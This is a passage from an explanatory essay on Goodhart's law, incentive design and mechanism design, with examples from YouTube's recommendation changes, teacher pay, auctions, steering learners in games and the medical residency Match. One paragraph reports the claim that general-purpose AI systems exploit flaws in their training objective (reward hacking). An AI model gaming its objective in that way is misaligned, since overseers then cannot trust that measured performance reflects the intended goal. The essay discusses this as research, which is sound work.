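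It falls because the worst posts can end up with the highest scores. When errors follow a power law, posts that need a larger error to clear the bar tend to overshoot it by more. With an exponent of 3.5, errors above some large x average about 1.67 times x. If the bar is 11, a post with a value of 1 needs an error of at least 10, and such posts score 17.7 on average when they clear it. A post with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 11, and the ones that clear the bar average 18.3. Among posts that clear the bar, a higher score is therefore a slight sign of lower value.

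A heavy tail can also help. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal among top posts approaches 1, so the platform should select as hard as it can. This might apply where a few items are far better than the rest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such results by what happens to the true value as selection becomes ever stricter:

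| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens to the goal | Conditions under which it is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades | Goal and error both normal, goal more variable than error, independent or not |
| Weak | Stays short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, power-law error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

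El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the terms differently. They called the law weak if the correlation among top scorers goes to zero and strong if it turns negative. The power-law example, in which the worst posts score highest, is strong by their definition but weak by the later paper's, because the true value falls to its average and no lower.

In the strong case of the table, a lighter error tail makes the expected goal fall faster as the bar rises. Doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the error has an exponent of 3, and to an eighth if the exponent is 4. This happens because large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and the lighter the tail, the lower the goal has to be to produce an error of a given size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the goal has no lower limit and selection drives it towards minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and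 has the same variance at every level of the goal. Designers therefore need to know more about a measure than that it is unbiased.

How selective a designer can safely be depends on how the largest errors are distributed, as well as on the correlation between proxy and goal, and designers usually have the least data on those errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, a designer should keep about the top half of candidates and be no choosier than that. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in the bell-curve example the correlation was just 0.71, and selecting the top 0.1% still helped. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, harm began only when selection reached about one in four million.

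Feeds may be especially prone to this problem because a recommendation can change the person who receives it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever an algorithm has shown them, and a designer whose test underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the algorithm with the best test result scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. The drift is built into the model, and they do not regard the result as compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that picking the top scorer on a test can turn out very badly even when the test correlates well with the goal.

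### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

The statistical results hold even if nobody reacts to the measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when people do react. An employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. A teacher, for example, is supposed to teach basic skills, which tests capture, and to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which tests mostly miss. Both take time and attention. A bonus for test scores encourages the teacher to spend more time on basic skills, and every hour spent on anything else now reduces the bonus the teacher can earn.

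If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, and the teacher would do some of the other work without a bonus, the best bonus is

value of an extra hour on basic skills − value of the other teaching it displaces

Suppose an hour spent on basic skills is worth 10 but displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 12 an hour. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2. The school would then want to penalise good results, but teachers could respond by lowering scores on purpose, so the sensible bonus is zero. If test scores are also noisy, the best positive bonus shrinks further, because the school has to compensate teachers who dislike risk for unpredictable pay.

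Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus is best under three conditions. The worker cares only about total effort, not which task it goes to. The job is worthless if the unmeasured task isn't done. And the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus.

In their home renovation example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. Suppose the builder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed fee, and the value of the work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. The builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get a value of 4 × 4 = 16. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder earns more by moving every hour to speed. Even if the bonus makes the builder work ten hours, the value is 10 × 0 = 0.

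The case for a fixed wage depends heavily on the third condition. Many earlier models assumed that nobody works without a bonus, in which case a fixed wage would get nothing done. The first two conditions describe an extreme case, and when they hold only partly, a weak bonus is usually better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support in the fast-food industry, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. In their model, franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because, unlike hired managers, they also own the long-term value of the restaurant and so have a reason to look after it.

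*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), applies the model to outright manipulation. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought in an estimated $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where test results had consequences for schools and teachers, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. In these cases the second task raises the measure but is worth nothing to the employer, and a stronger reward leads to more of it. Selection can produce the same imbalance even when nobody is seeking a bonus, as it did among the simulated labs.

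### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

YouTube used to suggest videos mainly based on how many clicks they received. People click before they watch, so this rewarded the title and the thumbnail more than the video. In a 2012 interview with WNYC Studios, YouTube's engineering director Cristos Goodrow described videos whose thumbnails showed the knockout from a boxing match, but which contained only somebody talking about the match. The "Reply Girls" attracted clicks with thumbnails that showed cleavage, and copied the tags of popular videos so that their own videos would appear next to them.

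In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the leading signal for suggestions, although clicks would still count. YouTube extended the change to search in October. Viewers who left a misleading video after a few seconds now counted against it. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that views, the old measure, immediately dropped by 20%, which the company was willing to accept.

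Other figures from that year are less consistent. According to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, the average time spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but the total time people spent on the site fell. In August, YouTube reported that total viewing time had risen as soon as it changed its suggestions. The two reports may cover different months. Watch time grew by about 50% a year in the following years, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, though nobody can say how much of that growth came from the new objective.

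The new measure was also flawed, because people do not value all the time they spend watching. Goodrow admitted that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube also scored videos by how much they lengthened the whole viewing session, so it favoured a video that led to three more over one that answered the viewer's question and ended the session. Some creators made their videos longer, and others made them shorter so that people would watch a larger share. YouTube told them that neither change would help. In 2015 the company noticed sensational tabloid material on people's homepages and began to demote it.

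How good a proxy watch time is depends on whose goal it stands for. YouTube's August post said that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do", and that more viewing would bring more revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find both a user-quality explanation and an advertising explanation of the change in the literature, and note that both can be true. Watch time was a very close proxy for the company's revenue, because longer sessions create more room for advertisements. For viewers, it was a better test than clicks of whether a video delivered what its thumbnail promised. Gamba and colleagues describe it as still unresolved whether watch time also tracks what viewers value in retrospect.

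### Asking people what they value

YouTube then began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what it calls "valued watchtime". By 2021 Goodrow was describing satisfaction as the most important thing for recommendations after responsibility, according to Tubefilter (2021).

This is a form of ranking by stated preferences, which orders items by what people say they value rather than what they do. It can detect regret, which watch time cannot. But behaviour produces far more data than surveys do, and it avoids the problem that one person's four stars may be another's three. Holmström adds that people with bad experiences are more likely to give feedback than people with good ones.

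Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The company holds back some real answers to check the predictions, but this check may miss the errors that matter most, because a model can be accurate for ordinary videos and still be wrong about those with the highest predicted ratings, which the ranking will promote. To detect such errors, YouTube would have to survey people specifically about the videos at the top.

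People can also be satisfied with something false or harmful. Goodrow's example is a viewer who is very happy with videos that claim the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge videos against published guidelines, trains a system on their judgements and demotes the videos that the system classes as borderline. YouTube says that in 2019 this led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent on borderline videos it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. But somebody at YouTube has to decide what counts as good information, which the survey was supposed to leave to viewers.

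Such a correction need not reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted tabloid material, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no demotion. The effect is small and the figure is YouTube's own, but it suggests that ranking by predicted watch time had not even maximised watch time.

### Other remedies and what they cost

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people use a metric, so a designer can only hope to reduce it. One way is to combine several measures. In the bell-curve example, half of any gain is real with one measure. Averaging two measures with independent errors raises the share to two thirds, and averaging four raises it to 80%. Similarly, Holmström proved that when setting pay, an extra signal is worth having, however noisy, if it provides information about the worker's actions that the existing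 signals do not.

The benefit shrinks quickly when measures share the same flaw. Likes, shares and comments, for example, may all rise with the same outrage. If the measures' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four measures give a real share of only 62%, and adding more can never raise it above two thirds. Heavy tails also cause problems, because one enormous error can distort the average of five measures. The median is safer, because three of the five have to be wrong together to distort it, but it ignores a single measure that is right about an exceptional case. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the best way of combining metrics to future research.

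Weak incentives reduce the pressure on a measure without improving the measure, and they also reduce effort on whatever it captures. An employer can weaken incentives by paying a fixed wage and telling the worker what to do, but a feed has no fixed wage and has to put some post first. The nearest equivalent is to let scores make less difference to how many people see a post, which also means showing more bad posts. If something else still rewards the measured task, selection continues, as it did under the pure lottery for grants. Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be better to give easily measured work to one person, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another person on a flatter wage. This does not work if the tasks are inseparable, as with a post's headline and its accuracy.

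A designer can also limit how hard the process optimises the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for such a limit on general-purpose AI systems, which tend to exploit flaws in their training objective (reward hacking). It argues that nobody can determine in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. The theorems support this, since the turning point depends on the tail of an error that the designer cannot observe. The paper also considers harm the plausible default. This goes further than the theorems, which include cases where harder selection always helps.

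If the errors follow a bell curve, a platform that cautiously stops at the top 10% of posts, when it could have gone to the top 0.1%, gives up almost half of the possible gain in true value. A designer could instead tighten selection gradually and, at each step, measure the goal itself on a random sample of the highest-scoring items. This would reveal a plateau or decline soon after it began, provided the goal can be measured by some slow and expensive method, such as careful fact-checking or interviews months later. The approach works less well when the harm takes years to appear or cannot be reversed.

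## What mechanism design proves possible and impossible

Even with a good measure of the goal, a designer depends on people who know things the designer does not, such as the smallest payment that would persuade them to check their next post. The third premise of the argument for steering is that some workable rule gets the wanted outcome from self-interested people at a bearable cost. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies what rules can achieve when people have private information and act in their own interest. Some of its theorems show that a goal can be reached, and others prove that it can't, sometimes with an exact figure for the shortfall.

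### Knowledge that no planner holds

The classic reason for doubt comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If one mind knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic, but Hayek argued that nobody ever has this information in one place. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half empty, which a shipper knows, or which machine is idle, which a manager knows. Statisticians cannot pass such knowledge to a central office, because they have to lump together things whose differences matter for the decision.

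Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's objection to central planning also applies to a platform that sets a ranking formula, even though the platform still lets people write what they like. A designer who wants a particular outcome has to know how people will respond to the formula, and their response depends on costs and preferences that only they know.

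The economist Leonid Hurwicz accepted Hayek's premise but concluded that a designer does not need to hold the knowledge if the rules give people a reason to reveal it. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 2007 economics award credits Hurwicz with starting the theory of mechanism design. In work from 1960 onwards, he treated markets, auctions and planning offices as examples of a mechanism, a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. He also saw that ordinary prices do not always give people a reason to reveal what they know. For example, a manufacturer that buys much of the world's tin can push the price down by pretending to need less.

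### A rule that rewards honesty

A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. In the strong version, truthful reporting is best whatever the others do, while in the weaker version it is best on average, provided the others are truthful too.

The second-price auction meets the strong version. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ann, 80 to Ben and 60 to Cara. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 80 and gains 20. She would gain the same 20 with any bid above 80, and she would lose the painting with any bid below 80. Ben could win by bidding more than 100, but he would then pay 100 for something worth 80 to him.

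The same argument works for any numbers. If a bidder's value is v and the highest rival bid is h, winning brings a gain of v − h, so the bidder wants to win exactly when v is above h. The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price, and bidding v wins in exactly those cases without any knowledge of h. The painting therefore went to the person who valued it most, even though the seller did not know anyone's value beforehand.

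In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, people bid less than their value and have to guess how much less. If all three bidders know that values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, bidding two thirds of one's value is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing strategy alone. Ann would win with a bid of about 67. The seller earns more under the second-price rule in this case, but both auctions bring in 50 on average across all possible values, so the seller loses no revenue on average by using the rule that encourages honest bids.

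The rules here keep anyone from gaining by being dishonest alone, but they don't prevent collusion. If Ben agreed to stay away, Ann would pay 60 instead of 80, and they could share the saving.

The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a truthful mechanism with the same outcome. We can prove this for the ordinary auction by adding an agent who asks each bidder for their true value and then bids two thirds of it for them. Anyone who could gain by lying to the agent could also gain by bidding differently in the original auction, but in equilibrium nobody can. The same construction works for much more complicated rules.

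The revelation principle lets theorists prove that no mechanism can reach a goal in equilibrium, because they only have to show that no truthful mechanism can. The principle is less useful as practical advice, since the truthful version of a mechanism may require people to describe all their preferences to an agent they have to trust.

### Voting without payments

Money helps the auction work, because Ben pays nothing if he loses the painting and Ann pays a price she did not choose if she wins it. Many groups have to decide without payments. Suppose a voting rule picks a winner from voters' rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always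 gets their favourite among the options that can win.

For example, suppose nine people vote on three candidates. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Four others prefer B, then A, then C. The ninth prefers C, then B, then A. If the candidate with the most first choices wins and ties go to the earlier letter, honest voting elects A. The ninth voter can elect B instead by ranking B first. A runoff between A and B would remove the reason to lie in this case, because the ninth voter's support would pass to B. But the theorem guarantees that under the runoff rule, some other set of preferences gives a voter a reason to lie.

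The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise or how easily voters can spot them. It also does not apply when there are only two options, where majority voting gives no one a reason to misreport their preference. With more options, truthful rules still exist if the designer knows something about the shape of people's preferences. Suppose five people share an office, their ideal temperatures are 17, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees, and each wants the thermostat as close to their ideal as possible. If the rule takes the average, honest reports give 20.6, and the person who wants 22 can get exactly that by reporting 29. If the rule takes the median, the result is 20, and the same person can only leave it there or lower it.

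The median protects against exaggeration as well as a single huge measurement error. By contrast, a platform that ranks posts by average user rating gives people a reason to give top marks to whatever they want to promote and the lowest marks to its rivals. The theorem doesn't apply to auctions for a reason similar to the thermostat's, since the seller can safely assume that everybody prefers to pay less.

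### One buyer, one seller

Payments create another difficulty, because someone has to fund them. Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 0.5 and a buyer values it at 0.8, and only they know these numbers. The designer could borrow from the second-price auction by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither person's report would affect their own price, so both could safely report honestly, and they would trade whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost. But the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8, so the designer has to provide the other 0.3.

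In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule avoids this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller, where only the buyer knows the buyer's value and only the seller knows the seller's cost. The value and the cost are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure trade is worthwhile. If both can walk away and no outsider contributes money, no mechanism makes them trade in every case where the value exceeds the cost.

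The size of the problem is easiest to see when value and cost are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0.8 can always act like a buyer with a value of 0.6, so the rule has to leave the first buyer enough to make this unattractive. Adding up these temptations, a truthful rule must give a buyer of value v an expected gain of at least

the sum, over all values s from 0 to v, of the chance that a buyer of value s gets to trade

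where the sum is an integral. If the two trade whenever it is worthwhile, a buyer of value s trades with probability s, because that is the chance that the cost is lower. The sum is then v²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. By symmetry the seller also needs 1/6. That makes 1/3 in total, but trade creates an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to pay in another 1/6 per meeting, as much as the trade is worth.

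The designer can reduce the bill by allowing trade only when the value exceeds the cost by some gap g. The averages per meeting become

gain from trade = (1 − g)² × (1 + 2g) / 6

gain owed to buyer and seller = (1 − g)³ / 3

The two are equal when 1 + 2g = 2(1 − g), which gives g = 1/4. A smaller gap requires a subsidy, and a larger one blocks more trade than necessary.

| Required gap | Chance of trade | Share of possible gain kept | Average subsidy per meeting |
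|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 0.167 |
| 0.10 | 40.5% | 97% | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 28.1% | 84% | none |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 50% | none (0.042 left over) |

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the rule with a gap of a quarter is the best unsubsidised rule. It blocks 44% of worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the gain, because the trades it blocks are the least valuable. Keeping 84% of the gain falls short of full efficiency, but it would be an improvement for many real institutions.

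A simple procedure can achieve this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of their value plus 1/12 and the seller asks for two thirds of their cost plus 1/4, so they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at 0.5.

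A fixed price of 0.5, which each side can accept or reject, would keep 75% of the possible gain. That is only nine percentage points below the optimum, and participants no longer need to guess how the other side will behave. A designer who is unsure how well people understand the rules might sensibly prefer the fixed price.

The loss also shrinks in larger markets, where one person's report has little influence on the price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) notes that such two-sided auctions combine private information more efficiently as the number of traders grows, which supports Hayek's view of markets. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle for a designer who must deal with only a few participants at a time.

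However, the two-price procedure has other equilibria, including one where the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing alone. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 award describes this as a common problem with two-sided auctions. In 1977, Eric Maskin, who shared the prize, worked out the conditions under which a designer can choose rules whose equilibria are all good. But people may not start in equilibrium, and where they end up can depend on how they learn.

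### Two hunters who learn

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The table shows what a hunter earns in a version with payoffs between 0 and 1.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag earns p on average and hunting hare earns 0.6 + 0.1p, so stag is better only when p is above two thirds. Hunters who start out distrustful can learn to hunt hare, which is the worse equilibrium, and stay there.

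Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, first presented in 2024, ask whether a designer can lead such players to the better equilibrium by paying them. They assume very little about how the players learn. A player's regret is what the best fixed choice would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the player earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as play continues. Many standard learning algorithms meet this condition.

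If payments are unlimited, the problem is trivial, because the designer can buy the behaviour. Zhang, Farina and colleagues therefore look for payments whose average per round shrinks to zero. Their method builds on an older idea of Monderer and Tennenholtz, that a promised payment costs nothing if the designer never has to pay it. In this stag hunt, the designer could promise 0.6 to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare, plus a small bonus for hunting stag in any case. Hunting stag then earns more than hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, so a no-regret learner has to move towards stag. Once both hunt stag, the designer pays only the bonus.

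Each round on hare adds at least the bonus to a hunter's regret, so a hunter can hunt hare in at most (regret / bonus) rounds. A tiny bonus costs little but allows more of these rounds, and each one can trigger a compensation payment to the other hunter. The best bonus is roughly the square root of the average regret. The table shows what the argument guarantees for each hunter if regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds.

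| Rounds | Bonus | Most time spent on hare | Highest average payment | Highest total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 3.3% | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.016 | 1.6 million |

The average payment falls towards zero, but Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total has to keep growing. With any fixed budget, the designer will fail to steer some no-regret learners over a long enough horizon. Their proof uses players who return to the bad equilibrium whenever the current payment offer leaves it an equilibrium. To move them, the designer has to offer payments that they will collect, which uses up at least a minimum amount of the budget each time. Eventually the money runs out and the players stay at the bad equilibrium. They have no regret, because neither could have done better by changing strategy alone.

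The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which careful posts earned more as they became more common and a two-round bonus started a lasting change. Authors in that example copied whatever had recently done well, so the feed stayed on its new course after the bonus ended. The theorem covers every no-regret learner, including those who revert as soon as the payments stop. A fixed budget can therefore be enough when the designer knows that participants copy recent successes, but a designer who knows only that they learn cannot count on it.

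Vanishing payments also work only if the target is an equilibrium. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma between platforms, each gains 0.2 per round by continuing to promote outrage, whatever the other does. The designer must then pay each platform at least 0.2 every round, indefinitely, because that gain never shrinks. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, for a game in which two players decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good. The designer knows the conditions and can send signals about them. Neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments can hold the players at every target, and the paper derives a minimum payment per round.

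The cost of steering therefore depends on whether the wanted behaviour would sustain itself once everybody had adopted it. If so, the designer pays mainly for the transition; otherwise the payments must continue for as long as the behaviour is to last, as with the original bonus for careful posts.

Some equilibria also require advice. Two drivers at a crossing do best if exactly one goes, and a traffic light achieves this by giving them different signals that each has reason to obey. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that payments alone cannot always lead learners to an equilibrium in which players have to randomise, but payments combined with private recommendations can. In most of their simulated games, payments capped at eight times the largest normal payoff were enough to bring the learners exactly to the target. The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results are better evidence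 about automated bidders than about people.

### When the designer sees only what happens

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer sees every choice. In games with several steps, a designer who sees only the moves players make cannot tell what they would have done at points the game did not reach. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a larger stag hunt to show that this limitation matters.

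There are n hunters. In most rounds, one hunter picked at random chooses alone between stag and hare, and gets 0.5 for hare or nothing for stag. In the other rounds, on average one in every n + 1, the hunters hunt as a group and choose in turn, starting with a random hunter. If they all choose stag, each gets 1, but if anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. A hunter choosing does not know whether the others are taking part.

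Suppose everyone is used to choosing hare. The designer could pay hunters whenever they choose stag, but they would keep collecting this payment after everyone had switched to stag, so the average payment would never vanish. Alternatively, the designer could pay a hunter only for choosing stag when the next hunter chooses hare, which never happens once everyone has switched. But while everyone still chooses hare, a hunter can earn this payment only when going first in a group hunt, and with n hunters, each goes first in just one round out of n(n + 1). To make up for the hares lost in all the other rounds, the payment has to exceed n/2 times the largest normal payoff, or 50 times with 100 hunters.

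No fixed cap on individual payments is therefore enough for every game of this type. The designer can still steer play if allowed to raise the cap as the horizon grows. The designer pays everyone a small bonus when all have followed the plan, and pays a large sum to those who followed it when somebody else did not. The average payment still goes to zero, but more slowly. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the guaranteed average by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 when the designer sees everything.

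Platforms are in much the same position as this designer. They see what authors publish but not what those authors would have published if readers or rivals had behaved differently.

### When the designer does not know what participants want

Choosing the payment of 0.6 in the stag hunt required knowing the payoffs, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planner had. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what a designer can achieve without it.

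Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, consider a designer who cannot pay a learner and can influence it only by playing the game. They construct an example in which the designer knows the learner's payoffs are one of two possibilities. Whatever the designer does, some no-regret learner can keep the designer from finding out which possibility is true in time to use that information. In one of the two cases, the designer earns a constant amount less per round than a fixed strategy could have earned against a learner who responded to it optimally. The designer can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates, for instance that the learner has two options and always shifts towards the better one.

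Payments change this result. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a designer who can pay participants and send them signals can learn the payoffs of any no-regret learners. These learners respond to their whole history, so earlier payments can distort their current choices. The designer therefore can't rely on simply raising the payment for an option until a participant switches to it.

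A designer can learn a single participant's preferences by repeatedly lowering the payment for whichever option the participant chooses and raising the payments for the alternatives. On average, the payments settle where all options are equally attractive. Suppose one option is worth 0.7 to the participant and another 0.3, and the two payments must add up to 2. The payments settle near 0.8 and 1.2, so that each option is worth 1.5 in total. The difference of 0.4 between the payments is how much more the participant values the first option. The designer can learn only such differences, but they are enough to predict the participant's choices.

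With several participants, the designer learns one person's payoffs at a time while paying the others enough to keep their actions fixed. The designer then calculates which outcome is best after payments and steers the participants towards it. Over time, the average result approaches the best that even a designer who knew the payoffs from the start could guarantee.

Learning the game takes many rounds, however. Ten times more precision requires about a hundred times more rounds, and the number of rounds also grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of combinations of actions. Ten participants with ten options each have ten billion combinations, so learning the whole game is infeasible for anything the size of a social network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a designer could steer well after learning only part of the game.

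*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that a designer can steer players to the best equilibrium that recommendations can support, with average payments that go to zero, even if the designer does not know the players' payoffs and sees only how each round turned out. To find out how much a player prefers one option to another, the designer tests two payments for choosing the less attractive one, such as 0.25 and 0.75. If the player chooses it at 0.75 but not at 0.25, the difference lies roughly between those amounts, and further tests narrow the range. These tests take up 10% of the rounds when there are 10,000, and 1% when there are 100 million.

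They also simulated the stag hunt with the payoffs in the table above. The players learned to follow the designer's recommendations almost immediately, but the designer took much longer to learn to recommend stag every time.

The designer labels each test, and the proof assumes that players learn separately under each label. A program can do this, but the assumption is hard to defend for people. Someone who received 0.75 yesterday will probably remember it when today's offer is 0.25, whatever its label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when there are several participants. Yorulmaz and Başar list replacing it with a more standard one as a goal for future research.

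### What real designers lack

These results partly answer Hayek, since a designer who starts out not knowing what people want can still elicit it. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) treats not knowing people's preferences as normal and proposes learning them from noisy responses while adjusting the incentives. But *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) points out that the designer's own incentives shape the data. If a platform has always paid well for short videos, it can learn little from its records about who would make long ones, so it has to try offers that look wasteful at the time.

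Time is a more serious constraint. In the stag hunt, 10,000 rounds were enough to guarantee that each hunter chose hare no more than 10% of the time. An automated bidder in an advertising auction may complete that many rounds in a day, but an author who posts daily would need 27 years. These guarantees cover the worst case, and the simulated learners were usually much faster. Still, the theorems give more support for steering fast algorithms than for steering people.

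The theorems also assume that the game stays the same while the designer learns it. Hayek thought economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and selection keeps producing variants that were not among the original options. For example, an author who invents a new format adds an option whose payoffs nobody has tested. When the options keep changing, a slow and precise learning method may do worse than a rough one that can start again quickly.

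The designer also has to recognise the behaviour that earns the payment. Hunting stag is easy to tell from hunting hare, but most real goals are harder to observe, and the designer then faces the same problem as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher example.

Participants may also try to influence the designer. A no-regret learner compares its earnings with what a fixed choice would have earned from the offers the designer actually made, and ignores how its behaviour affects later offers. A shrewder hunter who sees the designer raising the payment for stag has a reason to hold out for more. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies the harder case of a participant who plans ahead and may misreport, while the designer knows neither the participant's rewards nor how patient they are. More patient participants value future offers more relative to today's gain, so patient and well-organised groups are likely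 to be the hardest to learn about.

Finally, people have to believe the designer's promises. A promise to compensate the lone stag hunter is cheap only because it persuades the others to join. In the hunt with 100 people, the promised payment would have to be more than 50 times the normal reward. A hunter who doubts that the designer would pay that much will keep hunting hare, and the designer cannot establish a record of paying until somebody takes the risk.

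## What redesigned markets achieved and where they failed

Theorems about mechanisms assume that participants can act only within the designer's rules. Real participants can also make deals before a market opens, or avoid it. Roth (2023), in *Market Design and Maintenance*, therefore distinguishes theoretical mechanism design from practical market design, where the designer builds one marketplace inside a larger economy and has to make it more attractive than the alternatives. In practical market design, the third premise, that a workable rule exists with acceptable drawbacks, can fail even when such a rule is mathematically possible.

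The economist Alvin Roth led a redesign of the American market for new doctors and helped set up kidney exchange. His accounts are detailed and candid about setbacks, but he is assessing his own work.

### Hiring doctors two years early

New American doctors begin their careers with supervised hospital work, now called a residency. From about 1900, hospitals competed for good students by making offers slightly earlier than their rivals. By the 1940s they were hiring students two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about what the student would be good at.

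In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a fixed date, and hiring returned to the final year of medical school. Hospitals then competed by giving students less time to answer offers. A student with one offer and a place on a better hospital's waiting list wanted to wait, but hospitals wanted an immediate answer, sometimes during the phone call in which they made the offer.

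In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a central clearinghouse, now called the Match. Hospitals still interview students, but each side then submits a ranking of the other, and a procedure called deferred acceptance pairs them. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are applying to three hospitals, each with one post. Dana ranks the hospitals City, Lake, Hill; Eli ranks them City, Hill, Lake; and Fay ranks them Lake, City, Hill. City ranks the students Fay, Eli, Dana; Lake ranks them Dana, Fay, Eli; and Hill will take anyone.

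| Round | Applications | What the hospitals do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana and Eli to City, Fay to Lake | City holds Eli and rejects Dana; Lake holds Fay |
| 2 | Dana to Lake | Lake holds Dana and rejects Fay |
| 3 | Fay to City | City holds Fay and rejects Eli |
| 4 | Eli to Hill | Hill holds Eli, and the procedure ends |

Hospitals hold applications and accept none until the end, so nobody loses a better option by being slow. All three doctors missed their first choice, but each of those hospitals has somebody it prefers. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their current match. When a matching is unstable, people can easily find out, because a doctor with an offer from her third choice only has to phone her first two.

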